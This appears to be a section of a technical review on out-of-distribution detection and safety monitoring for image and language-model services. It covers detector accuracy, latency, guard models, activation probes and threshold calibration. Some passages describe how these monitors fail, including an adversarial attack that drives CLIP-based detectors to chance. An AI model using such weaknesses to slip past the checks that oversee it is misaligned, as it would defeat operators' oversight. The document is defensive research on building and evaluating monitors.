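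### Does the choice of detector matter on larger models?

A representation from a pretrained model can also go straight to a distance-based detector, without class labels or fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues tested whether the choice of detector still matters when the representation is good. Their 59 pairings of a model with a test include 51 with image models and eight with language models. In each, they compared two detectors that use the same frozen representation:

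- The label-free Mahalanobis detector describes the overall shape of the ID data.
- ReSCOPED trains a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the ID representations. It then applies SCOPED's ratio of slope to curvature, which describes the density around the new input.

Training ReSCOPED's diffusion model takes about two minutes on one graphics card. Barkley and colleagues chose the method's noise level using one pair of image sets, house numbers and celebrity faces, and kept that level for every other test. They found that a broad range of noise levels worked well for both images and text, so an operator may not have to tune the level for each task.

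The table gives AUROCs for the hardest image test and both language tests. For ImageNet-200, the OOD data are the near-OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. For CLINC150, they are requests that fit none of its 150 request types. SST consists of sentences from film reviews, and its OOD data come from other text collections.

| Frozen model | ID data | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
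| DINOv3, small | ImageNet-200 | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| DINOv3, base | ImageNet-200 | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet-200 | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| BERT | CLINC150 | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | CLINC150 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | CLINC150 | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | CLINC150 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| BERT | SST | 0.965 | 0.802 | 0.163 |
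| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | SST | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | SST | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | SST | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.002 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. Their best evidence comes from ImageNet-200, where the two detectors have room to differ but perform almost the same with the largest model. On easier tests, both detectors score close to perfect, so their results have to be similar.

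Detection did not always improve with model size. On SST, the Mahalanobis detector did better with BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, than with any of the Qwen3 models. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 model to 0.983 with the large one, but it rose from 0.864 to 0.970 on the harder test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

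A frozen model also needs to be fairly large before this approach beats a much simpler one. Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 from maximum softmax probability on the same near-OOD sets, using a classifier trained on the 200 ImageNet classes. The small DINOv3 model did much worse with either detector, and the base model roughly matched that score with ReSCOPED. Only the large model, with roughly 300 million parameters, was clearly better. But the DINOv3 detectors used no labels, so they could also work where no one has defined classes.

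ReSCOPED, the more elaborate detector, has no clear advantage over the Mahalanobis score on the largest models. It took an extra 5.4 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 to score a representation from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Mahalanobis score needs only about 6.6 million multiplications for that model's 2,560-dimensional representations. Storage is similar, at about 26 MB for the Mahalanobis covariance matrix and 32 MB for ReSCOPED's diffusion model, both in 32-bit numbers.

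The general conclusion goes further than the evidence. Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors, on language models with at most 4 billion parameters. On one of their two language tasks, the detectors already agreed at the smallest Qwen3 size. Both tasks use short texts, so they don't test whether averaging the token representations hides an unusual passage in a long prompt.

Detectors can still differ by more than 20 percentage points in AUROC on an even larger image model. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests several detectors on CLIP ViT-G, which has 1.8 billion parameters, about six times as many as the large DINOv3 model. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the class-based Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.73, while the relative Mahalanobis score reached 0.96. Among methods that don't use labels,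 nearest neighbours scored 0.88 and a Mahalanobis score based on automatically found clusters scored 0.73. Normalising the representations, as Müller and Hein do, might have reduced these differences.

Research on much larger language models suggests why simple detectors might work well on them. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) report that the representations of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters are isotropic, meaning that they spread about evenly in all directions, whereas those of smaller models in the BERT family are not. When representations crowd into a narrow cone, the angles between them are all small, and a detector has to correct for the uneven spread to find the differences that matter. With an even spread, the Mahalanobis distance is nearly proportional to the ordinary Euclidean distance, so a detector may not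 need a covariance matrix.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ID data to generate text, as in pretraining, whereas earlier work had trained a classifier. Barkley and colleagues kept their models frozen. The LLaMA study therefore supports a possible mechanism, but it doesn't confirm that the difference between Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED remains small at 65 billion parameters.

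Detectors that use the same representation can also share a weakness. The CLIP study altered CIFAR-10 images to make their representations resemble those of randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. After 250 steps of adjustment, nearest-neighbour AUROC on CLIP ViT-G fell from 0.88 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A score based on matches with class names fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Because the attack changes the representation, switching to another detector that uses it may not help. The attack requires gradients through the model, which someone who can only see a service's answers can't compute directly.

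### Does fine-tuning help or harm detection?

Fine-tuning could help a detector by making the ID classes form tighter clusters with more empty space around them. It could also harm detection by discarding information that isn't needed to distinguish the ID classes. The choice matters to deployers because fine-tuning a large model takes far more computation than fitting a detector to frozen representations.

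*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that fine-tuning all the parameters of a large vision transformer on labelled data is important for near-OOD detection. Barkley and colleagues dispute that this is still necessary. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the frozen large DINOv3 model, a score they describe as close to the fine-tuned results. A newer frozen model can therefore nearly match an older fine-tuned one, though fine-tuning DINOv3 might still improve detection.

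*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes a stronger case against fine-tuning. It compares fine-tuned CLIP models with linear probing, which keeps the model frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its representations. On five ImageNet tests with CLIP ViT-H, linear probing had an average AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.861 for fine-tuning.

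Part of that difference may come from the scores, since the probed model used energy and the fine-tuned model used maximum softmax probability. With probing on the larger CLIP ViT-G, energy beat maximum softmax probability by 1.3 percentage points on NINCO and by 4.8 on ImageNet-O. With the smaller CLIP ViT-B, fine-tuning was slightly better than probing on NINCO, at 0.81 compared with 0.79.

The study makes a fairer comparison with models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the ImageNet tests, it uses energy to score both approaches. On CIFAR, it scores the fine-tuned models with the Mahalanobis distance.

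| Model | NINCO, probing | NINCO, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, probing | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.954 | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L | 0.952 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.979 |
| ResNet-50 with ViT-B | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.962 |

Probing did better on NINCO with all three models, while fine-tuning did better on the CIFAR test with the two that contain a transformer. The paper concludes that researchers may have overlooked probing because many of them worked with small image sets. Probing also did better on ImageNet-O with the same models, by three to nine percentage points. But the images in ImageNet-O come from ImageNet-21K, so the models had probably learned about those classes during pretraining, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K may have made them forget some of what they learned. The advantage of probing could therefore be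 smaller for classes that are new to the pretrained model.

Linear probing needs labels, but CLIP can supply approximate ones. In pseudo-label probing, the CLIP study's method, CLIP labels each training image with the class name that matches it best, and a linear layer then learns from these labels. On five ImageNet tests, this raised average AUROC for CLIP ViT-G by 3.4 percentage points over using the matches with class names directly. With CLIP ViT-B, it did worse than direct matching on two tests, perhaps because more of the labels were wrong.

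The kind of fine-tuning also matters. Zhao and colleagues' mixture of experts also requires training, and it reduced errors much more than ordinary fine-tuning did. An experiment with ordinary fine-tuning therefore can't rule out a benefit from training designed for detection.

The evidence from language models is similarly mixed. Barkley and colleagues list earlier results in which a Mahalanobis detector on frozen BERT had an AUROC of 0.767 on CLINC150 and 0.933 on SST. Two kinds of additional training, continued pretraining on ID text and training to distinguish ID text from an auxiliary collection, raised these to 0.821 and 0.981. The frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than the adapted BERT on CLINC150, at 0.903, but worse on SST, at 0.951. Qwen3 is dozens of times larger than BERT, and Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune it, so the comparison can't separate the effects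 of fine-tuning and scale.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) defends fine-tuning with experiments on Llama and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. One detector it tests is the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model. Unlike a distance-based detector, this ratio doesn't depend on whether the representations form tight clusters, so it could work well even if fine-tuning had made the representations less useful.

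## Can a detector run inside a language-model service without slowing it?

A language model reads the whole prompt in one forward pass, then generates the answer with another pass for each token. Generation usually takes far longer. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) timed PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on a batch of 32 inputs of 512 tokens each. Reading the inputs took 28 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took 35 seconds. A detector that runs once per request therefore adds little to the total time, but one that runs throughout generation can slow the service a great deal.

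### One check or many

A detector can check the prompt before the large model processes it. At that point the detector has only the text, so it needs its own network to turn the text into a representation. But it then works with any model, and the large model doesn't process prompts that the detector flags.

Once the model has processed the prompt, a detector can reuse the model's representations. A Mahalanobis score then takes almost no extra computation, and flagging the prompt before generation starts avoids all the computation of generating a response.

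Checking the prompt doesn't show what the answer will contain. For example, a cookery assistant might start with a recipe and then give medical advice. To catch this, the detector has to check the answer, either every few tokens or once at the end. Checking only at the end takes less computation, but the service must then hold back the whole answer until the check finishes or withdraw text that the user has already read.

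Suppose a model takes 0.2 seconds to read a prompt and 20 milliseconds to generate each token, so a 500-token answer takes 10.2 seconds. The table shows how much time different detectors would add if generation stopped during every check. Hofmann and colleagues timed the Mahalanobis distance, and Barkley and colleagues report 5.4 milliseconds for ReSCOPED. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) timed both their own detector, T3, and Llama Guard, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

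| Detector | Time per check | Added by one check | Added by a check every 20 tokens | Added by a check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.5 ms | 0.0005 s | 0.01 s | 0.3 s |
| ReSCOPED | 5.4 ms | 0.005 s | 0.14 s | 2.7 s |
| T3 | 69 ms | 0.07 s | 1.7 s | 34 s |
| Llama Guard | 677 ms | 0.7 s | 17 s | 339 s |

These times come from three different graphics cards and different batch sizes, so only the large differences are meaningful. A single check adds less than a second in every case. With a check every 20 tokens, or 25 checks in all, ReSCOPED adds about 1% to the total time and T3 adds 17%, while Llama Guard makes the answer take more than two and a half times as long.

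The model can keep generating text during a check. T3 takes about as long as the model needs to generate three or four tokens, so it could run alongside the model and deliver its result a few tokens late. But the check still uses computing power, and a busy service may have none to spare if the detector shares a graphics card with the model.

Repeated checks also waste computation if the detector rereads the whole answer each time. For a 500-token answer checked every 20 tokens, it would process 20 tokens, then 40, and so on up to 500, for a total of 6,500. A detector that uses the model's own representations only has to process the new tokens at each check, or 500 in total.

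### From many tokens to one score

A language model produces a representation for every token, but most distance-based detectors need a single representation for the whole text. The simplest way to get one is to average the token representations. Another is to use the last token's representation, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. But the model uses that representation to predict the next token, so it may mostly reflect how the prompt ends.

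Averaging can remove the information that a detector needs. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average close to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot separate them.

AP-OOD, their method, learns which tokens to emphasise. For a text with token representations $z_1, \dots, z_S$ and a learned direction $w$, it computes a weighted average:

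$$\bar z(w) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{t=1}^{S} e^{\beta\, w^\top z_t}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours tokens that point along $w$. The detector uses $M$ such directions and compares the text with the training data along each of them:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(w_j^\top \bar z(w_j) - w_j^\top \mu_j\big)^2$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the same kind of weighted average, taken over the tokens of all the training texts. A large $d^2$ marks the text as OOD. Training finds directions that keep $d^2$ small for ID texts, and an extra term stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

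In the two-token example, take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The tokens of an ID text have values of 2 and −2 along $w$, and the first gets 98% of the weight, so the weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The average over all the ID training tokens is also 1.93, so $d^2$ is 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text. If $\beta$ is 0, every token gets the same weight and both texts have the same average. With $\beta = 0$ and as many directions as dimensions, the formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance.

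Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a version of PEGASUS fine-tuned to summarise BBC news. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID texts. When the OOD texts were CNN and Daily Mail articles, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged representations accepted 92% of them, and AP-OOD accepted 13%. Averaging did little harm when the OOD texts were plainly different from BBC news, as Reddit posts were. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 2% of those posts, and AP-OOD accepted almost none.

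AP-OOD also learns its directions differently from the Mahalanobis method, so pooling might not explain the whole gain. A further experiment kept AP-OOD's training and changed only $\beta$. The detector accepted 97% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles with $\beta = 0$ and 11% with $\beta = 0.25$, so averaging seems to be the main problem. But the share rose to 63% with $\beta = 2$. Hofmann and colleagues chose their settings using a separate collection of web text as sample outliers, and a deployer without a suitable collection might choose worse settings.

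The gains were smaller on other tasks. For a translation model, the average share of OOD texts accepted fell only from 80% to 75%. Only one test used the kind of model that chatbots use, in which a single network both reads and generates text. That model, Pythia-160M, has 160 million parameters. Average AUROC rose from 0.68 with the Mahalanobis distance to 0.87 with AP-OOD, but AP-OOD still accepted 91% of company annual reports, one of the five OOD sets. No evidence yet shows how much averaging loses in a model with billions of parameters.

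AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance. This adds 23% to PEGASUS's reading time but only 0.02% to the 35 seconds of generation, so stopping about one prompt in 5,000 would save as much computation as the detector uses. (A passage elsewhere in the paper puts reading at about a tenth of the total time, in which case AP-OOD would add about 2%.)

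### Learning what safe prompts look like

T3, from Ganguly and colleagues, doesn't use the served model's representations. It treats safe prompts as ID data and flags anything unlike them, so its training needs no harmful examples. It works as follows:

1. **Encode the text.** Three small text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into a vector, which T3 scales to length one.
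2. **Compare neighbourhoods.** T3 compares each vector with those of about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations, and computes four statistics.
3. **Score the statistics.** The three encoders give twelve numbers for each prompt. A one-class model, fitted only to the numbers of safe prompts, measures how unusual they are.

The last step has two versions. T3-GMM fits a mixture of bell curves to the safe numbers, and T3-OCSVM draws a boundary around them.

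The neighbourhood statistics use two kinds of region. The neighbourhood of a safe prompt extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. The neighbourhood of a new prompt extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other *new* prompts. T3 computes:

- **Precision**: whether the new prompt lies in the neighbourhood of at least one safe prompt.
- **Density**: how many safe prompts' neighbourhoods contain it, divided by $k$ times the number of safe prompts.
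- **Recall**: the share of safe prompts that lie in the new prompt's neighbourhood.
- **Coverage**: whether at least one safe prompt lies there.

Recall and coverage therefore depend on which other prompts T3 is testing. In a benchmark, a harmful prompt has many similar prompts from the same collection close by, so its neighbourhood is small and contains few safe prompts, which makes it look unusual. In live traffic, a rare harmful prompt would mostly have ordinary prompts as neighbours, so its neighbourhood would be larger and would probably contain safe prompts.

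A service that checks prompts one at a time could use only two of T3's four statistics, precision and density. In one experiment on four test sets, T3's error rate was at most 1.6% with all four statistics but 21% to 35% with those two alone.

### The cost of checking every 20 tokens

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and ran both on one H200 graphics card. T3 checked the answers every 20 tokens, in batches of 32 requests, while the model kept generating. This increased the total running time from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5%) for 500 prompts and from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds (6%) for 5,000 prompts.

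These overheads are far below the 17% in the latency budget because T3 checked many requests together while the model was generating. They are totals for the whole workload, so they don't measure how long any one user waited. If too few requests are ready to form a batch, the system can postpone the check, which would delay a warning.

The test generated answers with OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the three encoders. Ganguly and colleagues chose it because fast generation is a harder test for the detector. A larger model would take longer to generate answers, so T3's share of the work would shrink, but it might also leave less idle time on the card for T3 to use. The overhead could therefore rise or fall. The detector in this test compared prompts with only 1,000 safe examples, whereas most of the accuracy results come from the version with 40,000.

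T3 took 69 milliseconds to check a batch of eight finished answers. DuoGuard, a guard model with 500 million parameters, was faster at 41 milliseconds. Two other guard models were slower, with PolyGuard taking 256 milliseconds and Llama Guard taking 677.

### T3's uneven accuracy

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. At that threshold, the better version flags 2% of safe prompts in the test with OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, but 81% in the test with XSTest, a collection designed to reveal excessive refusals.

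The table probably uses the opposite convention, in which FPR95 is the share of harmful prompts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the paper gives its FPR95 as 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The T3 and guard columns give the best result for each test set.

| Harmful text | T3 | Trained guard models | Mahalanobis |
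|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2% | 53% | 97% |
| AdvBench | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 45% | 67% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 59% | 36% | 99% |
| XSTest | 81% | 78% | 100% |

T3 performs very well on the tweets but much worse on most collections of harmful requests. The abstract's claim of up to 40 times fewer errors than specialised safety models also depends on which model T3 is compared with. The paper compares T3's 2% on OffensEval with DuoGuard's 75%, but PolyGuard has 53% in the same table.

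The ranking changes again with AUROC. Averaged over six collections of harmful requests, T3-GMM scores 0.79 and T3-OCSVM 0.76, compared with 0.83 for PolyGuard and 0.84 for OpenAI's moderation service. Some guard models also do badly on FPR95 because they output only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves no threshold to adjust. When Ganguly and colleagues used Llama Guard's confidence instead of its label, its error on OffensEval fell from 100% to 70%.

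Older OOD detectors mostly have error rates above 90% in these tests. The team's setup may be part of the reason. A Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.94 in an illustration with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, but only 0.62 to 0.73 in the benchmark tests on toxic text.

### Harm or an unfamiliar source?

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different collections. OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe examples are instructions and conversations. A detector could separate them by learning that tweets don't look like instructions, without learning anything about offensiveness. Scoring inoffensive tweets from OffensEval would help show whether T3 detects offensiveness or the type of text.

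The same problem affects the tests of generalisation. T3 has an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that violate rules about code and human resources, but the safe prompts are general ones, not harmless questions about those subjects. Its scores are also steady across more than a dozen languages, but there too the harmful and safe prompts come from different collections. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content.

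Two tests draw both safe and toxic text from one source. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, every method had an AUROC close to 0.5. But the two responses in a pair can differ by a single word, and many of the "safe" ones contain toxic text, so it is hard to conclude much from this failure. OR-Bench is a better test because it includes both toxic prompts and safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. With the safe prompts as ID data, T3-OCSVM had an AUROC of 0.93, so T3 may detect something about harm. But if FPR95 has the same meaning here, T3-OCSVM accepted 25% of the toxic prompts, compared with 15% for Llama Guard.

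An operator who wants to keep a narrow-purpose service, such as a mathematics tutor, on its subject doesn't need a detector that can recognize harm. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly all methods, including the older ones, worked extremely well when mathematics problems were the ID data and topics such as cooking or philosophy were OOD.

### Guard models and activation probes

Guard models and activation probes learn from examples of both normal use and what the operator wants to stop, so they can ignore harmless differences, such as an unusual writing style. But someone has to decide which kinds of harm to include and collect or generate examples of them, and the detectors may miss new kinds of harm.

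In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), guard models that check both prompts and answers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic had already reduced the added computation by building the guards from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

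A probe needs far less computation than a separate model because it reads activations the main model has already produced. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model over the same text takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also attributes the saving to reusing existing activations.

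Probes need less computation than guard models and don't seem to be much less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, probes were about as good as fine-tuned guard models at stopping requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. In a preliminary comparison, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and several general language models used as monitors.

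*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic text, rather than real users' conversations, to recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on real-world data sets that differed from the training text, comparable to that of monitors built from medium-sized language models. The estimated compute savings assume that the activations are available without extra computation, which is realistic only for someone who runs the model.

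The same paper recommends using a probe as a first stage, with a monitor that uses more computation checking only the conversations the probe flags. If the probe flagged 2% of traffic and the second monitor added 23.7% to the computation for those conversations, average computation would rise by about 0.5%. An OOD detector could also serve as a first stage and catch unfamiliar inputs that the probe's training didn't cover, though it would also send many harmless ones to the second monitor.

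### What a customer of a closed model can use

A company that rents a model and can't see its activations can still check text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that text-based guards are easier to reuse across models than activation monitors, which depend on the representations of one model version.

A company could run an open text encoder on its own computers and fit a detector to its normal prompts. T3 could work this way because all three of its encoders are publicly available. Its AUROC reached about 0.9 with 1,000 safe examples. A company could gather that many from its own traffic if someone first checked that they were safe.

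A company can also use an open guard model or a commercial moderation service. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, Google's Perspective API had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on toxic text but only 0.68 to 0.79 on harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation service was more consistent, at 0.76 to 0.89 on toxic text and 0.81 to 0.89 on harmful requests. An external service adds a network delay. The company can hide this delay by sending the prompt to the service and the model at the same time and holding the answer until both respond.

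Some providers return the probability of each token in the answer. The customer can average the negative logarithms of these probabilities and flag answers to which the model gave low probabilities. This takes almost no computation, but it can't start until the model has begun to generate. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, an equivalent score had an average AUROC of 0.64 for summaries and 0.72 for translations. They attribute the lower figure for summaries to the many good summaries an article can have, since a model may give each one a low probability even when the article is familiar.

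The provider can run probes on the activations, but it doesn't know what each customer considers normal. The provider might block a request about weapons and still let a hospital's prescription chatbot answer tax questions. The hospital would have to catch those questions itself, with a detector that uses only the text.

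## How many false alarms would a detector raise in deployment, and how are thresholds kept valid?

A hospital that screens questions with its own detector has to decide which scores trigger an alarm, and its staff have to handle the alarms. If OOD questions are rare, most alarms will be false, even with a detector that does well on benchmarks.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector flags 95% of the OOD requests and 5% of the normal ones. The detector would raise 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones a day, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged only 0.1% of normal requests and still caught 95% of the OOD ones, it would raise 999 false alarms a day, and about half of all its alarms would be correct.

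In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of normal inputs that it flags, then

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table gives the share of alarms that are right when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | 5% of normal inputs flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
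|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

AUROC doesn't show this problem because it always compares one OOD input with one normal input, however rare OOD inputs are. It also averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99 but raise very different numbers of false alarms. With the first, 99% of OOD inputs score higher than every normal input and the other 1% score lower than all of them, so it can catch 990 of the day's 1,000 OOD requests without a false alarm. With the second, 1% of normal inputs score higher than every OOD input, so it can't catch any OOD requests without also raising 9,990 false alarms.

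Real scores are less extreme, but small differences in AUROC still matter. If normal and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of normal ones has an AUROC of 0.990. Catching the same share of OOD inputs with fifty times fewer false alarms, or 0.1% of normal inputs, requires an AUROC of 0.9996, only about one percentage point higher.

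### Setting a threshold from normal data

When an operator sets the threshold from held-out normal inputs, conformal methods can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. For $m$ held-out normal inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a new input $x$, they compute

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out inputs with } s(x_i)\ge s(x)}{m+1}$$

and flag $x$ if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$ scores. The chance that it lands in the top share $\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$. *iDECODe* (2022), an image detector that scores randomly transformed copies of its input, uses this reasoning to limit its false alarms.

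For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 held-out inputs. With 999, the detector flags an input only if it scores higher than all of them. With fewer, $p(x)$ cannot be as low as 0.001, so the detector never raises an alarm.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that a particular sample can give a higher rate. In an example from *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a detector calibrated for a 10% error rate has a 60% chance of staying at or below 10% and a 90% chance of staying at or below 12%. The uncertainty is larger, relative to the target, when alarms are rare. With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 0.1%, the true rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the target.

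A stricter threshold can provide a guarantee for the sample actually drawn. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure that keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ with a confidence the operator chooses. For 95% confidence in a rate of 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 normal inputs and must set the threshold at their highest score. With 100,000 normal inputs, the threshold could drop to about the 84th-highest score, which would catch more OOD inputs.

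None of this limits how many OOD inputs the detector misses. A threshold that flags 0.1% of normal inputs might catch nearly all OOD inputs or hardly any, and you can't tell which from normal data alone.

### When normal traffic drifts

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives two conditions for the average guarantee. The held-out inputs and new normal inputs must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The scoring rule must also stay fixed while it scores both.

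Live traffic can easily break exchangeability. A prescription chatbot calibrated in summer will get different questions in flu season, all of them legitimate. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 0.1%. If the new questions raise every normal score by one standard deviation, the detector flags 1.8% of normal requests, so a service with a million requests a day gets about 18,000 false alarms instead of about 1,000. The same drift causes a smaller relative increase at looser thresholds, for example from 5% to 26%.

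Inputs that depend on one another also break exchangeability. Each step of a robot's movement depends on the steps before it, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole runs instead of single steps. A chatbot operator could likewise calibrate on whole conversations, but would need many more messages to get the same number of calibration examples.

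An operator who knows how the traffic has changed can give more weight to the held-out inputs that resemble current traffic. Otherwise, the operator has to notice the change first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines OOD detection with statistical process control, which factories use to monitor production. This technique tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it moves outside its usual range. For the service in the example, the measurement could be the number of flagged requests. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would average 1,949 a day and, if requests were independent, rarely differ from that by more than 150. A day with 2,500 would be a clear sign of change, but someone would still have to read a sample of the flagged requests to find out whether normal traffic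 had drifted or more OOD requests had arrived.

Recalibrating on recent traffic can also make the threshold too strict, because that traffic contains OOD inputs. If the operator sets the threshold to flag the top 0.1% of all recent requests, the detector will raise 1,000 alarms a day in total. Catching 950 OOD requests took 1,949 alarms, so the stricter threshold will miss some of them. To avoid this, people have to remove OOD inputs from the calibration sample, especially those with the highest scores.

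### Adjusting the threshold from human feedback

People who review alarms also produce labelled OOD examples, which normal data can't provide. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use these labels to limit the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal. (They call this share the false positive rate, so their guarantee concerns missed OOD inputs and not false alarms.)

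At first, an expert labels every input. Once the detector has a usable threshold, the expert labels only the flagged inputs and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because only one in five accepted inputs is checked. From these labels, the method estimates the share of OOD inputs that each threshold would miss, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the most permissive threshold for which the total stays within the limit. The margin shrinks as the expert finds more OOD inputs, so the detector can gradually accept more normal inputs without review.

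Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, once the expert has found enough OOD inputs, the share of OOD inputs missed stays within the limit from then on, with a probability that the operator chooses. The proof assumes that inputs are independent, that the ID and OOD distributions do not change, and that the expert's labels are correct. In tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data and a limit of 5%, the method stayed within the limit, while a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of ID images far exceeded it. The tests used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires, because the proven margin is very conservative.

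The method needs far more labels when OOD inputs are rare. In simulations with artificial scores, Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how many inputs the expert had to label before the detector could accept any input by itself:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs labelled first | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
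| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |

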